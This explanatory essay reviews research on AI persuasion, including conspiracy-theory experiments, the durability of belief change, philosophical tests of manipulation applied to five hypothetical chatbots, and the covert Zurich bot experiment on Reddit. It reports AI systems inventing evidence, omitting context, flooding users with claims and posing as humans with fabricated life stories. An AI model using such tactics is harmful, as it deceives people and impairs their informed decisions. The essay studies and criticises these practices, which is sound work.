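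Lying may not help an AI persuade, but these results don't suggest that it hurts much either. People can rarely check a claim during a conversation, so training a model only to change opinions would do little to stop it from making things up. Accuracy and persuasiveness don't always trade off, though. Training open models on successful conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

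Telling an AI to be truthful doesn't guarantee that it will be equally accurate on both sides. Lin and colleagues told their AI to stick to facts, and most of its claims were accurate. Yet in all three countries, it made more inaccurate claims when it supported the right-leaning candidate. Vargiu and Nai suggest that political persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know".

### Arguing for conspiracy theories as well as against them

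Political positions often mix facts with values, so it can be hard to say which side is correct. Conspiracy theories allow a cleaner test. In four experiments published in 2026, Costello and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An AI fact-checker later rated 91 percent of the theories as false.

One participant suspected that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and put the chance at 49 out of 100. GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, and the participant's rating rose to 99. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and the rating fell to 10.

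This was an extreme case, but the averages also moved in both directions. The table covers the three experiments with GPT-4o. The last column gives the share of the AI's supporting claims that the fact-checker rated clearly false, first when the AI argued for the theory and then when it argued against it.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims (for / against) |
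|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for the false side as when it argued for the true side. The researchers can't be certain that the effects were equal, because there was no control group that talked about something unrelated. If ratings drift down by 2 points on their own, the AI in the first experiment raised belief by 15.6 points and lowered it by 10.1. But random assignment does establish that the AI's arguments caused the final gap of almost 26 points between the two groups.

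In these two experiments, participants also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial. A pooled analysis in the same article seems to give the opposite result, so it's unclear which AI people generally prefer. Either way, their ratings don't reliably show whether the AI told them the truth.

Instructing the AI to use only accurate information reduced its effect by more than 60 percent when it was assigned the false side, and left it almost as effective on the true side. Part of the reason is that the AI did not try to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began by presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14 points. Where the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64 percent of the standard model's. By a rough calculation,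 the conversations where it did not promote the theory account for a little under half of the reduction, and weaker arguments account for the rest.

The instruction may not explain the whole difference, because the people who talked with the accurate AI took part in a separate experiment and were about 11 years younger on average. But arguments against the theory worked about equally well in all three experiments, which suggests that those participants weren't simply harder to persuade.

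Even the accurate AI slightly raised belief in the theories. An AI can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which Costello and colleagues call *paltering*. For example, it could truthfully say that governments have tested chemicals on their own citizens without mentioning that aircraft trails are condensed water. Checking an AI's claims one by one would miss this problem. With the standard model, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation.

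The fourth experiment tested four newer models with 1,272 people. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Nobody had told GPT-5.2 to be accurate, so its behaviour must have come from how OpenAI built it. Whether an AI favours the truth therefore depends partly on its developer's choices.

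Some results do favour the truth. In the first experiment, when the AI argued against the theory, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points toward the AI's side, compared with 7 percent when it argued for the theory. Good evidence may be better at settling a question completely, but a ceiling effect could also explain some of the difference. Participants started at 55 on average, and someone at 65 could fall by 40 points but not rise by that much.

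Corrections more than reversed the effect of the AI's false arguments. After the first experiment, participants learned that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points and ended almost 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes and with an admission of deception. Someone who meets a misleading chatbot elsewhere may never get either, or may get them only after repeating the claims to friends.

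People were also more cautious about what they would post. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory increased that proportion by less than 9 points, whichever model was used, even when they changed beliefs about as much as the arguments against did. People may worry more about their reputation when they post than when they rate a belief privately.

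All of these participants were undecided, so the experiments don't show whether an AI could convince firm sceptics or make committed believers surer. They do show that a large change in belief is no evidence that the new belief is truer. The fact-checker rated about 2 percent of the participants' theories as true. If an AI had talked someone out of one of those, the change would have counted as a success on the same 0 to 100 scale, even though it left that person further from the truth.

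## Whether the change lasts and reaches attitudes and actions

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure a belief only a few minutes after the conversation, so they don't show whether the change lasts or affects other attitudes and behavior. Suppose a man distrusts the people who run elections in his county, and has stopped voting, because he is sure that officials rigged the 2020 election. An AI answers his evidence, and his rating of that belief falls from 90 to 70. It may be back at 90 within a month. If it stays at 70, he may distrust the county officials as much as before, and even if he comes to trust them, he may still not vote.

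### How quickly corrections fade

Belief in conspiracy theories was still lower two months after the debunking dialogues of Costello and colleagues. Ordinary fact-checks seem to wear off faster. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023) ran eight experiments with 17,629 people during the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign. Participants saw either a false claim circulating at the time, the claim followed by a PolitiFact fact-check, or, in the control group, neither. The fact-checks lowered belief by 10.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with the claim alone.

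The researchers then questioned the same people again. They had told everyone who saw only the false claim that it was false, so the follow-up compares people who saw both the claim and the fact-check with the control group. The original article reported that 66 percent of the effect remained after one week and 50 percent after more than two. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* later lowered these figures, which came from an earlier version of the analysis, to 49 and 34 percent. A separate coding error had mixed up ratings from different dates and made the effect after two weeks look statistically significant when it wasn't.

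The 34 percent also describes a typical correction poorly. The researchers followed six claims for more than two weeks. Fact-checks clearly reduced belief in five of them at first, but by the end only one of those effects was still detectable, and it had hardly faded. It was for the claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children from their parents.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about how long the effects of corrections last. Coppock and colleagues cite two studies, one conducted in three countries and the other in ten, in which about 40 percent of a correction's effect remained after two weeks. They also cite a study of COVID-19 corrections in the United States and Britain that found no lasting effect.

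An average like this doesn't show who has kept the change. According to a summary of the British study of 19 language models by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reprinted by Stetson University (2025), participants "retained their changed opinions 36% to 42% of the time" a month later. But an average effect can shrink to 40 percent of its original size because four in ten people keep all of their change and the rest keep none, or because everyone keeps four tenths of it and may still be drifting back.

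A view is entrenched partly because it is stable, so a rating that drops but recovers within two weeks shows that the argument weakened the view only temporarily. The debunking dialogues produce more lasting changes than the fact-checks do. It is hard to say why, because the two differ in length, topic and whether they answer a person's own reasons.

### Kidney markets after 18 weeks

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, followed people for longer after they talked with an AI. It measured an attitude rather than a belief by asking Americans how they felt about letting people buy and sell kidneys, from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). Most participants then had a short exchange with GPT-3.5, which argued for legal markets by appealing to overall welfare, moral duty or emotion, or by telling a story. The control group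 wrote a paragraph about their own position.

Right after the conversation, people who had talked with the AI had become about 0.4 standard deviations more favourable than the control group. After a week, the gap was about 0.25 standard deviations. At 7 and 18 weeks, it was below 0.2 and could have been due to chance.

The thesis nevertheless concludes that the change persisted at 18 weeks. Among participants still in the study who had talked with the AI, scores had risen from 3.95 to 4.27, a change unlikely to be due to chance, while the control group's had barely moved (3.61 to 3.57). But the effect of the AI is the difference between these two changes, which is 0.36 points with a standard error of about 0.25. Too few people remained at 18 weeks to rule out either no effect or one as large as the rise of nearly 0.6 points just after the conversation.

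Sheen also reports that only stories still had a significant effect at seven weeks. This is weak evidence that the effect of stories lasts longer, because the result only just reached significance, it was one of four such tests, and the differences between the four kinds of argument were well within what chance could produce.

Few people have an entrenched view on kidney markets, so a second experiment added free trade, which Sheen expected people to have thought about more. GPT-4o gave participants either their own party's reasons for supporting the policy or the other party's reasons for opposing it. These conversations shifted attitudes to free trade about as much as attitudes to kidney markets. When the experiment ended a week later, people who had talked with the AI were still more favourable than at the start, but the control group had also become more favourable, and the difference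 between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

### How dropout can flatter persistence

The kidney experiment began with 632 usable participants, and 350 remained after 18 weeks. Losing participants makes any estimate less precise and can make an effect look more durable than it is.

Suppose 100 people talk with an AI. Half of them score 20 points lower afterward and the other half don't change, so the average fall is 10 points. Two months later, the people who changed have gone halfway back, so the average fall is 5 points and half of the effect has survived. Now suppose 40 of the people who didn't change found the conversation annoying and ignore the invitation to the follow-up. The average fall among the 60 who return is 8.3 points, so it looks as if 83 percent of the original effect has survived.

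Researchers can avoid this mistake by using the same 60 people for both figures. Their average fall was 16.7 points at first and 8.3 later, so the correct answer is one half. Coppock and colleagues calculated persistence using only people who had answered both surveys. They also found no sign that seeing a fact-check affected whether people came back. But the method fails if the people whose beliefs recovered most are the ones who leave, because their recovery is never measured.

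Only about 54 percent of the people who talked with the AI about kidneys answered the last survey. If all the others had gone back to their original attitude, the rise of 0.32 points would shrink to about 0.17. Sheen argues that dropout probably made the effects look smaller, because people who already favoured kidney markets had less room to move. But the people who stayed had started at about 4 on a 9-point scale, so limited room doesn't seem a large problem.

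### From a belief to the attitude that rests on it

In a classic model that Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025), in *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences*, trace to Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, people add up their beliefs about something to form an attitude toward it:

attitude = *b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ + *b*₃*e*₃ + …

Here *b* is how strongly a person holds a belief, and *e* is how good or bad the person would find it if the belief were true. A woman might oppose a new railway because she believes it will cost too much (*e* = −5), destroy a wood (−3) and run half empty (−1). If she holds each belief with a strength of 0.8, her attitude is 0.8 × (−9), or −7.2. Evidence that halved the strength of her belief about the cost would move her attitude to −5.2. Evidence that did the same to her belief about passenger numbers would move it only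 to −6.8, a fifth as far.

Fact-checks of politicians often work like the correction about passengers. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested a correction to Trump's suggestion, in his 2016 convention speech, that crime was rising dramatically. Some participants read a news article that repeated the claim, and others read the same article with FBI statistics showing a long decline. In one sample, Trump supporters who read only the claim averaged 4.17 on a 5-point scale of how much they thought crime had risen, compared with 3.31 for those who also read the statistics. Even when the article added that Trump's campaign chairman disputed the statistics, the average was only 3.62.

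The fact-check hardly changed Trump supporters' opinion of him. On another 5-point scale, it lowered their rating of him by 0.10 in one sample and 0.21 in the other, and chance could explain both. A modest drop remains possible, since the second figure has a standard error of 0.13. Nyhan and colleagues ran a second experiment on the night of the first presidential debate, before people could have seen much fact-checking. Trump had spoken of jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio, and participants learned that unemployment had fallen in both states. Again Trump supporters' beliefs became more accurate and their view of him stayed the same.

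The 2020 experiments show the same pattern. Coppock and colleagues first reported an effect on attitudes of less than a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, but their code had included people who never saw the claim in question. The errata correct the effect to 0.80 points, which is still about one thirteenth of the effect on beliefs.

These results could mean that attitudes toward candidates don't change in response to facts, as people who stress identity might expect. They could also mean that researchers corrected beliefs that had little effect on those attitudes. Trump's claim about factory jobs was central to his campaign, but it may have had little to do with why a particular voter supported him.

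Liu, Velez and Scott Clifford tried to separate these explanations in *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025). They had a language model interview people about an issue on which they held a deep conviction, and ask which beliefs were central to it (*focal beliefs*). They then randomly assigned each person to read one of three texts written by a language model: an argument against the person's focal belief, an argument against a belief relevant to the issue that the person hadn't mentioned (a *distal belief*), or a placebo.

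Counterarguments weakened both focal and distal beliefs, and according to Liu's latest summary, the beliefs were still weaker ten days later. But arguments against focal beliefs changed attitudes more, and for longer, than arguments against distal ones. The result held in two large online samples.

The experiment is close to the test needed to settle the dispute over tailoring, since both groups read counterarguments on the same issue but only one group read counterarguments that addressed their own reasons. It suggests that tailoring to a person's reasons matters even if tailoring to age, income and party doesn't. It also weakens the case that important convictions resist argument, because a correction that leaves an attitude unchanged may have addressed a belief that the attitude wasn't based on.

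Focal beliefs may just be justifications that people invent for what they already feel. *Beyond Belief Change* (2026), Columbia University's announcement of a talk by Velez, describes them as beliefs that people use to *justify* their attitudes. But if they were only invented justifications, people could replace a weakened one with another, and arguing against it shouldn't have moved their attitudes more than arguing against any other belief. A more serious alternative explanation for the larger effect is that people pay closer attention to an argument about something they have just said. Researchers could check this by having some participants discuss the distal belief first.

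A lower belief rating after a debunking dialogue is therefore little evidence that related attitudes have changed, unless those attitudes depended on the theory. The man in the example may distrust county officials because he believes in the fraud. But he may just as well believe in the fraud because he already distrusted them, and then correcting the belief would leave the distrust in place.

### Petitions and donations

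*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after talking with an AI. Its two experiments included 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. The AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, on a topic such as child poverty, facial recognition or the voting system, without revealing this aim. The control group instead talked with an AI about something non-political, such as recycling. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

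In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, the AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave the organization about 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. In the second, with 9,950 people, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points, and people were 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25-pence donation to the organization. Support for the petition itself rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

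If the AI gets signatures by changing attitudes, the versions that raise support most should also collect the most signatures. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasive strategies in the second. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signatures was 0.05 in the first and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. Both estimates are very imprecise. With only eight strategies, 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

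The comparison between strategies is more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but both increased signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, giving facts was again among the best strategies for changing attitudes but was the worst for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6, and letting the AI choose freely among all the strategies added 23.7.

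Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether a ceiling on the attitude scale could explain this and concluded that it couldn't. They compare the pattern to the difference between persuading voters and mobilizing them. For example, someone who already dislikes factory farming may sign a petition about pigs simply because somebody asked and explained how.

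Most of the people the AI got to sign already agreed with the petition before the conversation, so a signature is poor evidence that an entrenched view has changed. A change of attitude is also poor evidence of future action, because an opponent who moves from 2 to 3 on a 7-point scale still opposes the petition and has no reason to sign it.

Changing beliefs can still affect behaviour. *Political and Nonpolitical Belief Change Elicits Behavioral Change* (Vlasceanu, McMahon and colleagues, 2023) found that changing people's beliefs changed their choices about donations, although on political topics the effect depended on party. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior* (Lee and Albarracín, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and describes the link between beliefs and behaviour as "often modest, variable, and context-dependent".

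The actions in the petition experiments also took little effort, and people took them within minutes of the conversation, in a survey that paid them for their attention. Signing a petition doesn't require a lasting change of mind, because the signature stays even if the signer loses interest the next day. But if the man who gave up voting talks with an AI in spring, any change in him has to last until November to affect whether he votes.

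## Where correction ends and manipulation begins

A change of mind can last for months, lead to action and still be the result of a trick. Suppose a woman believes that voting machines in her county switched votes in 2020. They didn't. Officials picked 2 percent of the paper ballots at random and counted them by hand, and the result matched the machines' totals. Five chatbots try to convince her:

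- The *open bot* says that it is an AI and that it will argue that the machines worked. It describes the hand count, including the 2 percent, and answers her questions with true facts.
- The *selective bot* also states only true facts. It says that officials counted ballots by hand and found no discrepancy. It leaves out the 2 percent so that she will think they counted every ballot.
- The *flooding bot* makes 40 claims in ten minutes, far more than she can check.
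- The *impostor* says that it is a retired poll worker who watched the count, and then gives the open bot's facts.
- The *sympathetic bot* admits to being an AI but says that her anger upsets it and that it has come to care about her. Its operator added these lines because people who feel understood argue less.

All five bots are right about the machines, so any objection must be to how they persuade her. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling manipulation from fair persuasion, and four of these tests lead to different conclusions about the bots.

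### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that it affects people's decisions without their awareness.

Susser and colleagues imagine that you love martinis but think you shouldn't drink. One group of friends parades martinis in front of you until you give in. Another group wants you to stay sober, so they post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know you will see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues think only the second group manipulated you, even though you made the better decision. You could see what the first group was doing and weigh it. If you found out about the second group's plan, you would realize you had been acting on someone else's reasons. This explains why people who discover they were manipulated say they feel like puppets.

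The standard counterexample is a guilt trip. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Nothing about this is hidden, but most people would call it manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that if she couldn't resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she acted on a bad reason. That keeps the definition intact, but the description is strained, because the father didn't threaten her and did more than offer a poor argument.

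Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds that the definition makes manipulation depend on the victim. Under it, a car salesman who appeals to a customer's pride has not manipulated the customer if the customer sees through it. The obvious remedy would then be to train customers to be more alert, even though the salesman is at fault. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because they also condemn *manipulative practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people, whether or not they succeed.

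It is also unclear how much a persuader has to reveal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues say no, because people can easily guess why the pictures are there. It would be different if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require them, hoping smokers would take up drinking. By the same standard, the open bot needn't explain why its examples are memorable. But if the company that made the voting machines had paid for the bot, the woman should know.

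### Too little reflection

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) describes a manipulator as someone who doesn't respect the victim's capacity for reflective choice.

Under this test, influence can be manipulative even when it is fully visible and factually correct. Suppose officials warn that your chance of dying of heart disease will triple unless you do something. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, it would rise only to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein considers the warning mildly manipulative because the officials chose wording that frightens people over wording that helps them judge the risk. He also gives the example of a campaign advertisement that takes accurate quotations out of context to make an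 opponent look ridiculous.

The word "sufficiently" is there because people influence each other all the time without prompting much reflection. A friend might describe a plan cheerfully, or a candidate might wear a smart suit to a job interview. The suit is little evidence of what the candidate is like to work with, but it would be odd to call it manipulation.

Susser and colleagues object that what counts as "sufficiently" engaging someone's reflection is a question about values. Sunstein thinks the police may trick a kidnapper to save a hostage. Susser and colleagues argue that if the trick is justified, the police engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they needed to, so by this definition they didn't manipulate him. Sunstein's answer is that "sufficiently" describes how much reflection took place, not whether the police had a good excuse. But this still doesn't settle how much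 reflection is enough, and reasonable people could disagree about the flooding bot for that reason alone.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

The philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation in 1996 as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. By those ideals, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), also by Noggle, illustrates this with Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. The definition doesn't require secrecy, so it can also cover many guilt trips.

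Noggle's 1996 version may not cover the father in Barnhill's example, though, because the standards are the manipulator's own, and the father sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel extremely guilty. For the same reason, someone who spreads panic about a vaccine and really is panicking would not be manipulating anyone. Other philosophers avoid this result by asking whether the belief or emotion is in fact faulty, but then a person who passes on an honest mistake might count as a manipulator.

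Nagging and peer pressure are harder for Noggle to explain. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may have no false beliefs. In 2025 Noggle replied that pressure works by inducing a different kind of mistake, in which people act against their better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince other philosophers. A parent could sensibly judge that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, and buying one would then not go against their better judgement.

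Susser and colleagues' second group of friends is a further counterexample, because true articles about alcohol led you to a decision that you yourself consider better. Noggle could deny that those friends manipulated you. The two definitions conflict here, and people's intuitions about the example probably differ too.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk looks at how the manipulator chooses a method. On this account, someone acts manipulatively if two things are true:

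1. They want another person to do, think or feel something, and use some method to bring it about.
2. They don't care whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk originally called this "carelessness" but later changed the term to "indifference". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk explains that "carelessness" suggested someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care. They are indifferent to whether the other person comes to see good reasons.

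Klenk's definition suits AI better than the others do. Susser and colleagues and Sunstein all think manipulation has to be intentional, and it is doubtful whether a language model intends anything. Suppose a company trains a model to produce whatever lowers people's ratings, and the model learns to flatter them. The company didn't choose flattery, but it also didn't check whether the model was giving people reasons, and Klenk can blame it for that. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar setup, in which models sent whichever draft reply a second model expected to change opinions most. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI makes such unwitting manipulation more likely.

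The main problem is that the definition is too broad. Parents get small children into their coats by turning it into a race, and don't care whether this reveals the reasons for wearing a coat. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and adds that manipulation is often permissible. His position is consistent, but it means that calling a chatbot manipulative is no longer a criticism. A critic would still have to explain why the chatbot's indifference to revealing reasons wrongs an adult when the parents' indifference doesn't wrong a child.

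### Verdicts on the five bots

The table applies each definition to the five bots.

| Bot | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Faulty states (Noggle, 1996) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | No | No | No, unless its operator would have used any method that worked |
| Selective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flooding | Only if it hides why it makes so many claims | Probably | Only if it is meant to leave her with a false belief or unjustified confidence | Yes, if the number is meant to wear her down |
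| Impostor | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Sympathetic | Yes, if she thinks the feeling is real | Borderline | Yes, if it is meant to make her think so | Depends on why the operator added the sympathy |

None of the four definitions rules out that the selective bot and the impostor are manipulative, and for practical purposes that may be enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it often matters less to define manipulation than to identify the feature people object to and ask whether it is a problem. That feature is easy to identify here, because in both cases someone set out to give the woman a false belief, either about how many ballots officials had counted or about who was talking to her.

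Susser and colleagues would judge the flooding bot differently from Sunstein because they disagree about whether awareness protects people. For Susser and colleagues, the woman can see that she is getting 40 claims, so she can take the flood into account, for example by deciding to ignore it. Sunstein would ask whether she could think about what she read. Sunstein has the stronger argument, since knowing that you can't check 40 claims doesn't help you check them. But an AI that gives 40 accurate facts to someone who asked for all the evidence isn't manipulating her. The bot could fix most of the problem by slowing down, giving its sources and saying which three or four facts matter most.

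The open bot also raises the question of whether manipulation shows up in the transcript at all. Imagine two operators whose bots write exactly the same words. One chose facts because they would help the woman see why the machines' totals can be trusted. The other tested lies, flattery and facts, and chose facts because they scored best. Under Klenk's definition, only the second is manipulating her. But she gets the same reasons from either bot and can check them equally well, so it's hard to see how one operator wrongs her and the other doesn't. The second operator's attitude matters more as a warning, because that operator will switch to lies as soon as they score better.

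In the debunking study by Costello and colleagues, the prompt told the AI to "very effectively persuade" people. Out of context, that sounds like the indifference Klenk describes, but the researchers also wanted the AI to address each person's reasons. The prompt alone isn't enough to determine whether the AI manipulated anyone. It would be better to check the transcripts for omissions and false claims.

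Whether the sympathetic bot is manipulating the woman depends largely on whether we judge the sentence or the whole conversation. "I have come to care about you" gives her no reason to trust the machines. But if it calms her enough to read about the hand count, she may see more reasons than she would in a colder conversation. People constantly ease conversations this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts much of this behavior as manipulation and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. The bot could avoid the problem by saying something true, such as that many people were angry after the election and that wanting proof is reasonable.

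### Whether a true conclusion excuses the method

None of the four definitions makes an exception for true conclusions, so the selective bot's operator couldn't rule out manipulation by pointing out that the machines really did count correctly. In an example from Susser and colleagues, friends manipulate you toward a decision that you endorse, and Klenk thinks well-meaning officials can manipulate the public. Another philosopher, Massimo Renzo, argues that a manipulator can also wrong people by getting them to do the right thing for the wrong reason.

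A good result could still justify manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates two ways this might happen. Manipulation might always count against an action but sometimes be outweighed, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Or there might be only a presumption against manipulation, which disappears in some situations, such as a bluff in a game. The difference matters when an honest method would work equally well. The interrogator should then use that method if manipulation always counts against an action, but has no need to if the presumption has disappeared.

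Correcting a false belief is more like the interrogation than the game, because people don't agree to be fooled when they discuss an election. So anyone who defends the trick has to show that it was needed, and the evidence is mostly against that. *Just the Facts* found that the debunking dialogue worked even when people knew its aim. The selective bot's trick was also unnecessary, because a random sample of 2 percent can be good evidence and the bot could have explained why.

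The best evidence for letting a chatbot pose as a human is that Ballot and colleagues' chatbot lowered belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories by about 6 points more when people thought it was human. Someone who thinks those beliefs lead to deaths might consider the lie justified. But the gap may be overstated, and Boissin and colleagues found no such advantage. People may also discover the lie. A woman who learns that the "poll worker" was a program has a new reason to think that someone is covering up the truth about the machines.

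Whoever decides which conclusions are true can be wrong. Some of the people who bring a conspiracy theory to a debunking bot will be right about it. An operator who allows tricks in a good cause will use them on those people too, and they'll have a harder time noticing the error because the tricks are designed to hide it. Sunstein argues similarly that manipulation can benefit people if the manipulator is well informed and cares about their interests, but that someone who avoids giving reasons may well have other interests in mind.

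### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A real case combined several of these methods. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post replies there. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes their method.

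The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. In the first, the AI saw only the post. In the second, another model also read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts, and an AI judge picked one in a knockout tournament. The account usually waited about 15 minutes before posting it. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content. According to the researchers, no user voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments.

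404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some of the bots used invented life stories, posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with the author's inferred traits | 18% |
| AI with the post only | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
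| Human users | 3% |

The AI's lead is less certain than these rates suggest. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded 583 that were later deleted. If people were more likely to delete a post when the replies annoyed them, the AI's rate is too high. In the worst case, where no deleted post produced a delta, it would fall to about 7 percent, assuming the three groups were similar in size. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 percent. Both figures are still more than double the human rate, though the human comments included hasty replies. A delta is also a weak measure of persuasion, since posters can award one for a minor concession, and people who post on this forum have asked to be challenged. The profiling made no clear difference (18 percent against 17), so the researchers intruded on people's histories for little or no gain in persuasion.

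The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI," they wrote, as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). They also called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias agreed in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that the experiment was unethical. Notebookcheck reports that the moderators also accused the researchers of switching from the values-based arguments the ethics committee had approved to personalized ones it hadn't.

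The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the topic was important enough to justify it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. They also argued that none of the comments had advocated harmful positions, but that doesn't answer the complaint, which was about how the bots argued. Readers give a survivor's opinion on sexual violence extra weight because of what the survivor has been through, and the bot that claimed to be a survivor had been through nothing of the kind. The forum's users had agreed to hear opposing arguments, which favours the researchers, but the rules gave them reason to expect those arguments from people. All four definitions count against the invented identities, as they do against the impostor.

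Experimenting on people without their consent is a separate wrong from manipulating them. If the bots had disclosed that they were AI and argued honestly, they wouldn't have manipulated anyone, but the researchers would still have lacked consent.

The university became stricter over time. Before the experiment, its ethics committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, a spokesperson said in an article reprinted by the AI Incident Database. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers did not follow it. When the moderators complained, the university first replied that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal, according to another article in the AI Incident Database. It also issued the principal investigator a formal warning, the moderators told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated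 posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The committee then announced a stricter review process that would include coordinating with online communities before such experiments.

The moderators had asked the university to block publication. The researchers eventually decided "of their own accord" not to publish, the university told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). By then Reddit was preparing formal legal demands (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

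### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some manipulation by AI. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, while the Zurich bots were still posting. It applies only if several conditions are all met, so it does not cover the impostor that talks to the woman about voting machines, which fails at least one of them.

| Condition | Does the impostor meet it? |
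|---|---|
| Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Yes, because it lies about who is speaking |
| The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | Possibly, if the lie affects what she does as well as what she believes |
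| This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Not if she only changes her mind, but perhaps if she then decides to vote |
| The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to | Almost certainly not |

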